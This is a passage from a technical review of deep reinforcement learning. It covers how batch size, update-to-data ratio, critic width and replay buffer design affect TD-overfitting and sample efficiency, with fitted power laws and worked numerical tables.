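The average number of draws per stored transition is the update-to-data (UTD) ratio times the batch size, so raising either one repeats the data more. Rybkin and colleagues reasoned that if high UTD ratios cause overfitting by repeating the same data, smaller batches should reduce it. They tested this on cheetah-run, dog-stand and quadruped-walk from the DeepMind Control Suite, using BRO, a variant of SAC with a large, regularised critic. They measured overfitting against the 16 newest transitions and found that it increased with the UTD ratio. At a fixed ratio, smaller batches reduced it substantially.

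Part of that effect may come from how overfitting is measured. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which helps the critic reach a lower training error. If training error falls from 0.10 to 0.07 while the error on the newest transitions stays at 0.30, the measured overfitting rises from 0.20 to 0.23, even though the critic is no worse on new data.

### Power laws for batch size and learning rate

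In supervised learning, the noise in the gradient gives a rough guide to the "critical" batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. This size is roughly the variance of the gradient from a single example divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Rybkin and colleagues estimated it for their critics by comparing gradients from batches of 64 and 1,024, and found that these estimates correlated little with the batch sizes that worked best. The best batch size was also almost uncorrelated with the best learning rate.

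Both did depend strongly on the UTD ratio, $\sigma$. The researchers defined the best setting as the one that reached a target return with the least data, and fitted a power law to each:

$$B^*(\sigma)=\beta_B\,\sigma^{-0.47},\qquad \eta^*(\sigma)=\beta_\eta\,\sigma^{-0.26}$$

Here $B^*$ is the best batch size and $\eta^*$ the best learning rate. All the DeepMind Control tasks share the two exponents, while $\beta_B$ and $\beta_\eta$ are the best values for a particular task at a ratio of 1. For cheetah-run, $\beta_B$ is 564.9, slightly above the largest batch they tried (512), and $\beta_\eta$ is 0.000625. The laws then give these settings:

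| UTD ratio | Best batch size | Best learning rate | Average draws per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 | 0.000625 | 565 |
| 2 | 408 | 0.00052 | 816 |
| 4 | 294 | 0.00044 | 1,178 |
| 8 | 213 | 0.00036 | 1,701 |

The best batch size falls by 62% as the ratio rises from 1 to 8, but the average number of draws still triples. Keeping the number of draws constant would require an exponent of −1, which gives a batch size of only 71 at a ratio of 8. So if repetition does harm, the benefits of extra training outweigh some of that harm. On four OpenAI Gym tasks with ordinary SAC, the exponent for batch size was −0.33, even further from −1.

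Results from one more task, Franka-Push, are hard to explain by repetition. In this task, a simulated robot arm pushes an object, and the researchers used an algorithm designed for thousands of simulations running in parallel. Their UTD ratios ranged from 1/65,536 to 1/1,024 and their batch sizes from 512 to 8,192, so the average transition was drawn at most 8 times, and less than once in most combinations of these settings. The best batch size still fell as the UTD ratio rose. An alternative explanation is that noise averages out over many updates, so an agent that makes few updates needs each one to be more precise. This would produce an inverse relationship between batch size and UTD ratio without any overfitting.

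Rybkin and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate by plasticity loss rather than overfitting. They expected large steps towards the current targets to leave the network less able to fit later ones. Critics trained with higher learning rates developed larger weights, which other researchers have associated with plasticity loss, but the team did not directly test whether those critics had become harder to train.

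When batch size and learning rate were both adjusted, higher ratios reduced the amount of data needed. According to the fitted curve for the Gym tasks, SAC needs about 55% less data to reach the target return at a ratio of 8 than at a ratio of 1. The adjusted settings also beat a fixed batch size and learning rate, by a larger margin at higher ratios. These results are more favourable to high ratios than those of Nikishin and colleagues, whose SAC agents scored worse at 9 updates per step than at 1. However, the tasks differ, and the newer study counts only the data an agent needs to reach the target for the first time, so an agent that later collapsed would still count as a success.

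### TD-overfitting in small critics

Those power laws apply to a fixed network size. Preston Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) also varied the size in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. (Preston Fu is not the Justin Fu who led the experiments on small problems in the previous section.) They trained BRO at a fixed depth and learning rate, with critics 256 to 4,096 units wide, batch sizes from 4 to 4,096, and UTD ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

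To measure held-out error, they ran a second copy of the environment with a different random seed. The current policy acted in both copies throughout training, but the transitions from the second went into a validation buffer that the critic never trained on. The validation buffer therefore held data from the same sequence of policies as the replay buffer.

They report the errors in most detail for h1-crawl, a HumanoidBench task in which a simulated humanoid has to crawl. At a UTD ratio of 1:

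- Wider critics had lower training error and lower held-out error.
- Larger batches generally reduced training error at every width.
- In critics 256 or 512 units wide, held-out error levelled off or rose as the batches grew.
- Wider critics could use larger batches before held-out error began to rise.

Fu and colleagues call the rise in held-out error in small critics TD-overfitting. Its effects were also visible in the agents' performance. For small critics at low UTD ratios on h1-crawl, performance fell steadily as batch size grew, so they tested batches no larger than 64 in that part of their search. SAC's usual batch size of 256 would have been too large.

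The smallest critics were the most vulnerable to overfitting, whereas in supervised learning small networks are usually less likely to overfit because they have less capacity to memorise. The researchers conclude that memorisation is not the cause, since larger networks had lower error on both the training and held-out data. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because large networks in supervised learning can also memorise their training data and still generalise better than small ones.

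The benefits of width may also depend on the critic's design. BRO's critic has normalisation layers, and the agent periodically resets its networks. Bu and colleagues found that combining greater width with larger batches made unnormalised critics diverge much more often, so widening such a critic to allow larger batches could reduce overfitting but cause divergence.

### How larger batches could harm a small critic

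The explanation that Fu and colleagues propose depends on the targets changing as the critic learns:

1. A narrow critic has few features, so it has to use the same ones for many different states and actions. Fitting one batch therefore changes its values elsewhere, including the values of next actions that appear in targets.
2. The target network follows the critic, so these unintended changes enter the targets.
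3. The critic trains towards the altered targets. Its error on held-out transitions can rise, because both the estimates and the targets there have moved.
4. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient, so each update moves the critic more directly towards its current targets. If the targets are poor, the critic follows them more closely.

A wide critic can adjust its values for some transitions with less effect on others. This makes its targets more likely to be good, so fitting them closely is an advantage.

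In step 4, the noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so going from 16 to 1,024 transitions reduces it by a factor of 8. The noise would average out over many updates anyway, so it's less obvious why this should change where the critic ends up. One possible explanation is that Adam, the optimiser SAC normally uses, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Suppose the average gradient has size 1 and the noise from a single transition has size 8. With batches of 16, the noise is 2 and the average movement in the right direction is about $1/\sqrt{1+2^2}=0.45$ of the learning rate. With batches of 1,024, the noise is 0.25 and the average movement is about 0.97 of the learning rate. The larger batch would make the critic follow its targets about twice as fast.

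If that were the whole problem, a lower learning rate should solve it. But in a separate search, Fu and colleagues found that the best learning rate tended to increase with batch size (a correlation of 0.42). This evidence against the simple explanation is weak because they tried only four learning rates and the best was always one of the middle two.

Another test of the explanation is to change how fast the targets move. The researchers varied the fraction $\tau$ by which the target network moves towards the critic at each update, from 0.0005 to 0.2, and fitted a power law to the resulting errors. Their fits imply the following changes in held-out error when $\tau$ becomes ten times larger:

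| Critic width | h1-crawl | h1-stand |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | +8% | +35% |
| 1,024 | +6% | +5% |
| 2,048 | +4% | −9% |

Faster target updates raised the error most in the narrowest critic on both tasks, as the explanation predicts. But the effects on h1-crawl are small, the individual measurements are noisy, and the researchers see no strong relationship between network size and sensitivity to $\tau$.

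### The passive critic

In a more direct experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a passive critic to fit the targets that the main critic produced. Both critics learned from the same batches and targets, but the passive critic's values never entered a target or influenced the actor. The researchers could therefore make one critic wide and the other narrow.

Across several tasks, widening the main critic, which supplied the targets, reduced the passive critic's error much more than widening the passive critic did. When the main critic was 512 units wide, the passive critic had a high held-out error at any width. Widening the passive critic to 2,048 units improved the fit only slightly, and on h1-crawl its held-out error rose or fell only slowly during training. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units fit the targets quite well, and their held-out error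 fell. They underfit somewhat, but this did much less harm than targets from a narrow main critic.

These results show that a narrow critic's high held-out error is not caused by a lack of capacity to fit its targets. A passive critic with ample capacity also had a high held-out error, and one with little capacity had a low error when its targets came from a wide network.

The researchers conclude that the quality of the targets governs overfitting in TD learning. The experiment supports this if "quality" means how well a network that fits the targets on some transitions can predict them on others. The researchers did not compare the targets with the returns the policy obtained, so the experiment cannot show that the wide critic's targets were closer to the true values. Targets can be consistent and easy to predict without being accurate, as in the earlier examples of low Bellman error with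 wrong values.

Widening the main critic changes the collected data as well as the targets, because the actor learns from the main critic and so behaves differently. Some of the improvement in the passive critic could come from that data. Li and colleagues controlled for this in the experiments where they trained every agent on the same recorded transitions, and training the passive critic on a shared recording would control for it here.

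### A joint rule for batch size

From these results, Fu and colleagues derived a rule for the best batch size given the UTD ratio $\sigma$ and the number of weights in the network, $N$:

$$\tilde B(\sigma,N)\approx\frac{a}{\sigma^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+b\,N^{-\beta}}$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between tasks. The first factor is a power law in the UTD ratio, as in the earlier study. The second grows with network size but never exceeds 1, so beyond a certain size a larger network no longer allows a larger batch. Because the two factors are separate, a researcher can search over batch size and UTD ratio at one network size, then over batch size and network size at one UTD ratio, without trying every combination of the three.

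On h1-crawl, $a=1{,}681$, $\alpha=0.30$, $b=6.01\times10^7$ and $\beta=1.12$. For a network with a million weights and a UTD ratio of 1, $b\,N^{-\beta}$ is about 11.5, and the best batch is $1{,}681/12.5\approx135$. With ten million weights, $b\,N^{-\beta}$ falls to 0.87 and the best batch rises to about 900. The same calculation for all four tasks on which they fitted the rule shows how much the effect of network size varies:

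| Task | 1 million weights, ratio 1 | 10 million weights, ratio 1 | 10 million weights, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1-crawl | 135 | 900 | 480 |
| h1-pole | 630 | 720 | 440 |
| h1-stand | 1,450 | 1,460 | 830 |
| humanoid-stand | 470 | 720 | 260 |

On every task, the best batch size falls as the UTD ratio rises. The effect of network size varies, however. A tenfold larger network allows a batch nearly seven times larger on h1-crawl but makes almost no difference on h1-stand. The fitted curve for h1-stand is flat above about a million weights, and below that it drops so sharply that a network of 340,000 weights would get a batch smaller than one transition. Network size therefore matters most on the task that the researchers use to illustrate TD-overfitting.

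The rule's predictions were off by 48.9% on average, compared with 55.1% for a simpler rule in which the logarithm of the batch size changes linearly with the logarithms of the ratio and the network size. Fu and colleagues regard such a large error as harmless because many batch sizes work reasonably well. They compared the amount of data that agents needed to reach the target return at different distances from the best batch size:

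| Batch size relative to the best | Extra data needed |
|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 52% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 38% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 26% |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 22% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 16% |
| 2 to 4 times | 18% |
| 4 to 8 times | 19% |
| 8 to 16 times | 30% |

Batches four to eight times too large required 19% more data, while batches four to eight times too small required 38% more. So overly large batches, which risk TD-overfitting, did less harm on average than overly small ones. The averages include wide critics, which tolerate large batches, so they probably understate how much extra data narrow critics need when the batch is too large. At a UTD ratio of 8, the best batch size differed by a factor of about 40 between network sizes, so reusing one network's best batch size for another could be a larger error than any in the table.

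The researchers also tested a single fixed batch size while increasing the UTD ratio and network size together, as they recommend for larger computing budgets. This needed only 3% more data on average than adjusting the batch size each time. The difference was small partly because a larger network needs a larger batch and a higher UTD ratio needs a smaller one, so the two adjustments partly cancel when both increase. Putting all the extra computation into a higher UTD ratio needed 26% more data than the recommended mixture, and putting it all into a larger network needed 11% more.

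The success of the batch-size rule is not independent evidence for TD-overfitting. Fu and colleagues describe $\tilde B$ as the largest batch size before held-out error starts to rise, but they fitted it to the batch size that reached the target return with the least data. The rule would be equally useful if large batches slowed learning for some other reason.

### Repetition or poor targets

Rybkin and colleagues attribute the harm from large batches to repetition, while Fu and colleagues attribute it to poor targets. Their measurements do not settle the disagreement, because comparing TD error on the training data with TD error on the newest transitions measures the whole gap, while comparing it with TD error on a validation buffer measures only the part due to memorisation.

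A larger batch could improve one measure and worsen the other. Suppose it lowered training error from 0.10 to 0.07 and held-out error from 0.14 to 0.12, but raised current-policy error from 0.30 to 0.34. Held-out error has fallen, so there is no TD-overfitting. But the whole gap between training and current-policy error has grown from 0.20 to 0.27, and the critic has become less accurate on data from the current policy. Neither study reports all three errors for the same critics, so we can't rule this out for the wide critics that seemed to benefit from large batches.

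The two explanations predict different effects of network size. If large batches do harm by repeating the data, they should harm a wide critic at least as much as a narrow one, because the wide critic trains on each transition just as often and has more capacity to memorise it. If the harm comes from poor targets caused by shared features, a wide critic should be affected less. The results on h1-crawl clearly support the second explanation, since the same batch size, and hence the same amount of repetition, raised held-out error in narrow critics but not in wide ones.

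Repetition has better support as an explanation for the effect of the UTD ratio. At any given width, the best batch size falls as the ratio rises, and as the network becomes very large, the ratio becomes the only term in the rule that limits batch size. But the exponents on the four tasks range from 0.24 to 0.49, well below the 1 needed to keep repetition constant. The poor-target explanation also predicts that the best batch size falls as the ratio rises, because more updates move the targets further for each new transition. Increasing the batch size while lowering the UTD ratio in proportion, at several widths, would distinguish the two explanations better than any experiment in either study.

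### Other evidence on large batches

Before either study, *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reported that smaller batches generally improved four agents that learn values on Atari games, with the original DQN as the exception. For QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, batches of 8 significantly improved performance on 38 of 60 games. Fu and colleagues argue that such results apply to the small networks used at the time. That would be consistent with their own findings, though the Atari experiments did not measure held-out TD error.

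Work on fixed datasets has found more severe failures. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained robot agents on OGBench, a collection of navigation and manipulation tasks. The success rates of two TD-based methods, FQL and FAC, fell to zero at batch sizes between 2,048 and 4,096. The paper's own method did not collapse at batch sizes up to 8,192. It searches for the lowest values that satisfy a set of inequalities. For example, the value of a stored action must be at least its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The method has no target network and doesn't regress towards a moving target.

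This fits the idea that large batches are harmful because they make a critic follow bad targets. But the new critic also evaluates only the actions in the dataset, never the policy's actions, which removes the unseen next actions that can inflate ordinary targets. Either change could explain why it tolerated larger batches.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) confirms that larger batches of separate transitions either failed to help TD learning or made it worse. Its method instead samples stretches of consecutive transitions and adds a penalty when the critic's values contradict the rewards along them. For instance, the value of an action should not be lower than the rewards the agent went on to collect plus the discounted value of the state it reached. Longer stretches put more transitions into each update, and success rates rose with stretch length on all three combinations of task and policy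 tested.

The most extreme comparison was on humanoidmaze-giant, where a simulated humanoid may need thousands of steps to cross a maze. With 8,192 transitions per update, ordinary TD learning never solved any of the five versions of the task, while the new method succeeded 75.7% of the time. Rewards on this task are never positive, so correct values cannot exceed zero. Yet in 14 of 15 TD runs the average value rose above zero and eventually exceeded 900 in magnitude, which looks like value divergence. Repetition was modest, since the million offline updates drew each of the dataset's 100 million transitions only about 82 times. The comparison did not include smaller batches on the same maze, so it does not show that the large batch caused the divergence.

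Results with stored data are mixed. *SMAC* (2026) studies agents that train on a fixed dataset before continuing online, and reports that larger batches uniformly improved performance in the offline phase. Larger batches also generally helped during online training, except with TD3+BC, which did not recover from its initial drop in performance at any batch size. The batch size at which TD learning starts to degrade evidently depends on the algorithm and the data.

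Large batches have worked best where new data are plentiful. *FastTD3* (2025) describes training humanoid robots in many simulations at once with batches of 32,768, and attributes their success to the variety of data in each batch. *FlashSAC* (2026) combines batches of 2,048 with networks of 2.5 million weights and 1,024 parallel simulations. It makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, so it draws each transition four times on average, compared with 256 times for standard SAC. A large batch therefore need not involve much repetition, and both explanations would predict FlashSAC's success. The algorithm also limits how fast the critic can change, which may contribute.

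The best batch size may change during a single run, too. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, starts with small batches and enlarges them as the policy settles down. The method compares the policy before and after a series of updates on 2,048 recent states and calculates the share of states, $\delta$, in which the preferred action has changed. It then chooses how many steps $L$ to collect from each simulation before the next round of training:

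$$L=L_{\max}-(L_{\max}-L_{\min})\,\frac{\log(\delta/\delta_{\min})}{\log(\delta_{\max}/\delta_{\min})}$$

Values of $\delta$ below $\delta_{\min}$ or above $\delta_{\max}$ are set to the nearer limit. For example, if $\delta_{\min}$ were 1%, $\delta_{\max}$ were 10%, and $L$ could vary between 32 and 128 steps, a policy that changed its action in 3.2% of states would collect about 80 steps. On Atari games, larger networks combined with larger batches gave the best results.

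PQN, the base algorithm in Park's experiments, has no replay buffer. It trains on each new set of transitions for a fixed number of passes and then discards them, so larger batches reduce the number of updates per transition without increasing repetition. The gains are therefore weak evidence about overfitting to old data, but they show that large batches and large networks can work well together in TD learning when the data come from recent policies and the targets have become more stable.

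## How the contents and sampling of the replay buffer matter

The size of the replay buffer limits how old its data can be. Near the end of a million-step run, a buffer of 50,000 transitions holds only the last 5% of the agent's experience, most of it from policies close to the current one. A buffer of a million transitions still holds the random actions from the start. A small buffer therefore tends to limit the shift part of the TD error gap, but it gives the critic few distinct transitions, which makes memorisation easier. A large buffer covers more states and actions, including mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, but more of its data are out of date.

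A smaller buffer replays each transition as many times as a larger one, but over a shorter period. At a UTD ratio of 1 with batches of 256, each transition is drawn an average of 256 times, over 50,000 steps if the buffer holds 50,000 transitions and over a million steps if it holds a million.

*Policy as Data* includes a test of SAC on MuJoCo tasks with buffers of 50,000 to a million transitions. Averaged over the tasks, returns peaked with a buffer of about 100,000 transitions and fell as the buffer grew further. The average uses scores rescaled to each task's best and worst result, so it doesn't show how much the raw returns changed. The benefit of varied data can outweigh the harm from old data, though. In small problems studied by Justin Fu and colleagues, training from the replay buffer gave lower error under the current policy than training on that policy's own transitions.

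### Variance, coverage and staleness

Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, separate the benefits of a large sample from those of a relevant one. Their critic takes the policy as an extra input, but their analysis of replay holds the policy fixed, so it works as it would for an ordinary linear critic. The algorithm draws stored transition $i$ with probability $w_i$, makes $K$ updates, copies the critic into the target network, and repeats the cycle $T$ times. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected squared value error under the current policy is at most

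$$\underbrace{\frac{c_1\,\mathcal V(w)}{(1-\gamma)^3}}_{\text{finite-buffer variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{c_2\,\mathcal C(w)}{K(1-\gamma)^4}}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{\frac{3\gamma^{2T}}{(1-\gamma)^2}}_{\text{target network}}$$

Let $\phi_i$ be the features of transition $i$, and let $A$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the current policy. With $\Sigma_w=\sum_i w_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ and $M_w=\sum_i w_i^2\phi_i\phi_i^\top$,

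$$\mathcal V(w)=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(A\,\Sigma_w^{-1}M_w\Sigma_w^{-1}\big),\qquad \mathcal C(w)=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(A\,\Sigma_w^{-1}\big)$$

The variance term is the error that arises because the buffer is only a sample, and training the critic on it for longer does not remove this error. The coverage term is large when the algorithm rarely draws the kinds of transition that matter under the current policy, and more updates reduce this term.

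For example, suppose the critic learns one value for each of two regions, X and Y, and the current policy spends 80% of its time in X and 20% in Y. The buffer holds 100 old transitions, 10 of them in X, and 20 new ones, 16 of them in X.

| Sampling | $\mathcal V$ | $\mathcal C$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 transitions equally | 0.033 | 3.9 |
| Only the 20 new ones | 0.100 | 2.0 |

Using only the new data halves the coverage term and triples the variance term. If we ignore the constants and the powers of $1-\gamma$, the new data alone give the lower total for up to 29 updates, and the whole buffer does after that. Bai and colleagues prove that uniform sampling always minimises the variance term, so the best sampling scheme approaches uniform as $K$ grows.

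That seems to imply that old data is most useful to agents that make many updates. However, the bound assumes that transitions are independent and that the critic can represent the true values exactly. Under the bound, extra updates never do harm, so it doesn't account for the failures that high UTD ratios cause in practice.

Bai and colleagues also tried a version for neural networks, using the critic's last hidden layer as the features and reweighting the transitions within each batch. The agent learned faster on dog-run. On humanoid-run, reweighting from the start did not help, so they switched it on after 90,000 steps in three of the four runs. They present that result as a diagnostic, not a controlled comparison.

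*Policy as Data* adds a separate term for staleness. Its algorithm stores each state and action with the critic's estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. It then fits the next policy to an average of these stored estimates. After $T$ rounds of training, with data from the last $t^\zeta$ rounds kept at round $t$, the average shortfall from a good comparison policy is at most of the order of

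$$\frac{\ln T}{T}+\underbrace{T^{\zeta-1}}_{\text{staleness}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}\,\Big(\epsilon_{\text{fit}}+\epsilon_{\text{critic}}+\underbrace{T^{-\zeta/2}}_{\text{finite-buffer variance}}\Big)$$

plus a fixed cost for the entropy bonus. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is large if the buffer covers the comparison policy's states poorly, and the two $\epsilon$ terms are the fitting error and the critic's bias. A longer window raises the staleness term and lowers the variance term. They shrink at the same rate when $\zeta=2/3$, which means keeping the last 100 rounds at round 1,000 and the last 10,000 at round one million. The window grows, but it makes up a falling share of the run.

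This theorem covers the actor but not a TD critic. The stored advantages come from earlier policies and keep their old values, whereas a TD algorithm recomputes its targets each time it draws a transition. The proof also assumes that the policy changes more and more slowly. The experiments support keeping some history. A window of about 24 rounds beat a window of one round on seven of eight MuJoCo tasks, and raised the return on Humanoid from 500 to 3,768.

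### Separating capacity from age

Enlarging a buffer changes both the number of transitions and the age of the oldest ones. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, varied the two separately. They measured age by the number of gradient steps since the agent collected a transition, which gives a simple relation:

$$\text{UTD ratio}=\frac{\text{age of the oldest policy}}{\text{buffer capacity}}$$

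DQN usually stores a million transitions and makes one update every four steps, so the oldest transitions in a full buffer come from a policy 250,000 updates old. If the buffer is made ten times larger, the agent has to collect ten times as many transitions per update to keep that age the same. Age is only a rough guide to distribution shift, because some policies change quickly and others return to earlier behaviour.

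The researchers tested Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, on 14 Atari games with three runs each. The table gives the median percentage change in performance from the default setting.

| Buffer capacity (transitions) | Oldest policy 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9 | −70.0 | −78.1 | −74.9 |
| 316,000 | +12.4 | −57.4 | −73.9 | −76.6 |
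| 1 million | +16.9 | 0.0 | −56.8 | −77.4 |
| 3.16 million | not run | +13.0 | −16.7 | −72.1 |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3 | +28.7 | −54.6 |

Performance generally improved with larger buffers at a given age and with fresher data at a given capacity. The main exception was the buffer of ten million, where reducing the age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the median. That drop came from two games with very rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents that sampled only from recent policies did not seem to find the rewards.

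Every agent made the same number of gradient updates, so agents with lower UTD ratios also collected more experience. The agent with a buffer of a million transitions and an age of 25,000 collected ten times as much experience in each game as the default agent. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh data may therefore come from having more data in total.

Comparing settings with the same UTD ratio removes this problem. At the default ratio of 0.25, performance was 31.9% lower with a buffer of 100,000 transitions than with one million, and 28.7% higher with ten million, even though larger buffers hold older data. Capacity mattered little at ratios of 0.079 and 0.025, where new data were plentiful and a tenfold larger buffer added only 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. It also mattered little at a ratio of 25, where the agent made far too many updates and performance was more than 75% below the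 default with either buffer size tested.

Fedus and colleagues suggest that wider coverage may keep the critic from overfitting a small set of states and actions. They did not measure held-out error, so this remains a conjecture.

### Why multi-step returns mattered

Increasing the buffer from one million to ten million transitions barely changed the original DQN's performance (+0.1% at a fixed UTD ratio and −0.4% at a fixed age), but improved Rainbow's by 28.7% and 18.3%. The version of Rainbow tested differs from DQN in four ways: it uses the Adam optimiser, predicts a distribution of returns, samples transitions with large TD errors more often, and builds its targets from several steps of reward (multi-step targets). Fedus and colleagues added each component to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, using 20 games. Multi-step targets were the only component that made DQN benefit from the larger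 buffer when added, and the only one that stopped Rainbow from benefiting when removed.

The $n$-step target, here with $n=3$, is

$$y=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^n\max_a Q_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+n},a)$$

This result is surprising because such a target uses several steps of an old policy's actions without correction, and a larger buffer holds data from older policies.

One possible explanation is that multi-step targets rely less on bootstrapping. They multiply the critic's estimate by $\gamma^3\approx0.97$ instead of 0.99, which could offset the instability of older data. To test this, the researchers gave DQN a one-step target with the smaller multiplier, $r+\gamma^n\max_a Q$, but it still gained nothing from a larger buffer. Ordinary DQN also gained nothing from a larger buffer when they held the age of the data fixed, even though that should have limited the instability.

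Variance explains more of the benefit that multi-step agents get from a larger buffer. Summing several random rewards gives a noisier target, and a larger, more varied buffer could average out some of the noise. Atari experiments often use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action whatever the agent chooses. Without sticky actions, multi-step agents gained less from a larger buffer, and the difference increased with $n$. They still gained something, so Fedus and colleagues conclude that variance is only part of the explanation.

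SAC works best with a buffer size near 100,000, which fits this pattern because SAC normally uses one-step targets. The comparison is loose because the tasks and algorithms differ.

### Prioritising large TD errors

Changing how often the algorithm draws each transition can alter the training distribution without changing the buffer. Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2016, favours transitions with large TD errors $\delta_i$. Apart from a small constant that keeps every probability above zero, the probability of drawing transition $i$ from a buffer of $N$, and its weight in the loss, are

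$$P(i)=\frac{|\delta_i|^\alpha}{\sum_j|\delta_j|^\alpha},\qquad u_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With the usual settings of $\alpha=0.6$ and a $\beta$ that rises from 0.4 to 1 during training, the algorithm draws a transition with a TD error of 8 about 3.5 times as often as one with an error of 1. At the start of training, the loss weights reduce the larger-error transition's influence to about 2.1 times that of the other. By the end, when $\beta=1$, the weights cancel the extra draws, so the expected update is the same as under uniform sampling.

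Prioritised replay is meant to spread information about a rare reward backwards quickly. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested this on a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end. The task was to learn the values of a policy that moves at random. With a table of values, every prioritised method learned faster than uniform sampling. With a small neural network, the simplest prioritised method made the value error rise early in training before it fell. This method draws transitions in proportion to their TD error and does not correct for the uneven sampling.

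Their explanation involves both generalisation and bootstrapping. Repeatedly sampling the rewarded transition also raises the network's values for nearby states. Those values enter other targets, creating new TD errors that lead to more sampling. Updating the target network less often reduced the early rise, as expected under this explanation, but it also slowed the spread of information that prioritisation was supposed to speed up. The finding fits the higher rate of soft divergence that van Hasselt and colleagues saw with prioritised sampling on Atari.

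TD errors can also be large because outcomes are random, as in the earlier example of an action that ends the episode with +1 or −1. A prioritised algorithm would keep drawing that transition without learning from it. Panahi and colleagues replaced the observed error with a second network's estimate of the expected error, which averages out the noise. This worked better than the simplest version of prioritised replay on a chain with a noisy reward.

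None of these variants had a consistent advantage once the agent had to choose its own actions. On the same chain, tabular learning with uniform sampling did at least as well as the standard prioritised methods, and with neural networks the differences were too small to distinguish over 50 runs. Prioritisation also did not learn faster than uniform sampling on four other small control problems, with 100 runs each, although the method based on expected errors had fewer sudden collapses on one of them, a grid world with a cliff. These tasks are much simpler than Atari, where the original method improved scores, but the researchers designed the chain to bring out the benefits of prioritisation.

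### Weighting transitions towards the current policy

A transition can have a large TD error even if the current policy would not produce it. To correct for distribution shift, the algorithm would have to weight each transition by the density ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ from the earlier discussion of policy change. This weighting removes bias but increases variance.

Suppose one region holds 10% of the buffer but accounts for 50% of the current policy's steps, and the squared TD error is 1 inside it and 0.1 elsewhere. The average error under the current policy is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.1=0.55$, but the buffer average is only $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$. Weighting transitions by density ratios, 5 inside the region and 0.56 elsewhere, raises the expected estimate to 0.55, but the estimate then depends mostly on a tenth of the transitions. In a batch of 16, one extra transition from the region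 raises it by 0.31.

A compromise is to take the square root of each weight and rescale the results to average 1. The table shows the root-mean-square error of each estimate, which combines bias and variance.

| Weights | Average estimate | Bias | Total error, batch of 16 | Total error, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | −0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Square root of the density ratio | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
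| Full density ratio | 0.55 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

With 16 transitions, full weighting is no better than none because the extra variance cancels the benefit, but with 256, full weighting is clearly best. The gradient of the loss is also an average over the batch, so weighting affects it similarly. Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data, which could make memorisation easier. A buffer of 100,000 transitions with these full weights is equivalent to about 36,000 equally weighted ones.

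In practice, the density ratio is unknown and the algorithm has to estimate it. Samarth Sinha and colleagues proposed a method with two buffers, a small one of recent transitions and a large one of everything. A network learns to tell the two apart. If it sees equal numbers from each and gives a state-action pair a probability $p$ of being recent, the estimated ratio is $w=p/(1-p)$. A pair with $p=0.8$ gets a ratio of 4. The critic then minimises

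$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\!\left[\hat w(s,a)\,\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-y\big)^2\right],\qquad \hat w=\frac{w^{1/T}}{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[w^{1/T}]}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls the compromise between bias and variance. $T=1$ gives the full density ratio and $T=2$ gives the square-root weights in the table. The researchers added this weighting to SAC and TD3 and reported faster learning on OpenAI Gym tasks.

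Like DisCor, density-ratio weighting can only reweight what the buffer already holds, so it cannot make up for a missing next action.

### Discarding old transitions

Remember and Forget Experience Replay, which Guido Novati and Petros Koumoutsakos published in 2019, avoids extreme weights by skipping transitions. The agent stores the action probabilities of the collection policy $\beta_i$ with each transition and compares them with those of the current policy:

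$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\beta_i(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad \text{use transition } i \text{ only if }\; \frac1{c}<\rho_i<c$$

With $c=5$, the algorithm ignores a transition if its action has become more than five times as likely or less than a fifth as likely. These limits tighten during training. If too many stored transitions fall outside them, a penalty holds the policy closer to the stored behaviour. Novati and Koumoutsakos combined the method with three kinds of off-policy algorithm and found consistent improvements on continuous control tasks. They tested the skipping rule together with the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing the data.

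The rule also skips actions that the current policy strongly prefers, whereas density-ratio weighting would emphasise them. It therefore limits variance more than it corrects bias. Because $\rho_i$ compares only actions, a transition passes if the current policy would take the same action in that state, even if it would never reach that state.

RLx2, a method from 2022 for training sparse networks with most of their connections removed, changes the size of the buffer instead. It takes the $m$ oldest transitions and measures how far their actions are from the ones the current policy would choose:

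$$D=\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{oldest }m}\lVert\pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert_2$$

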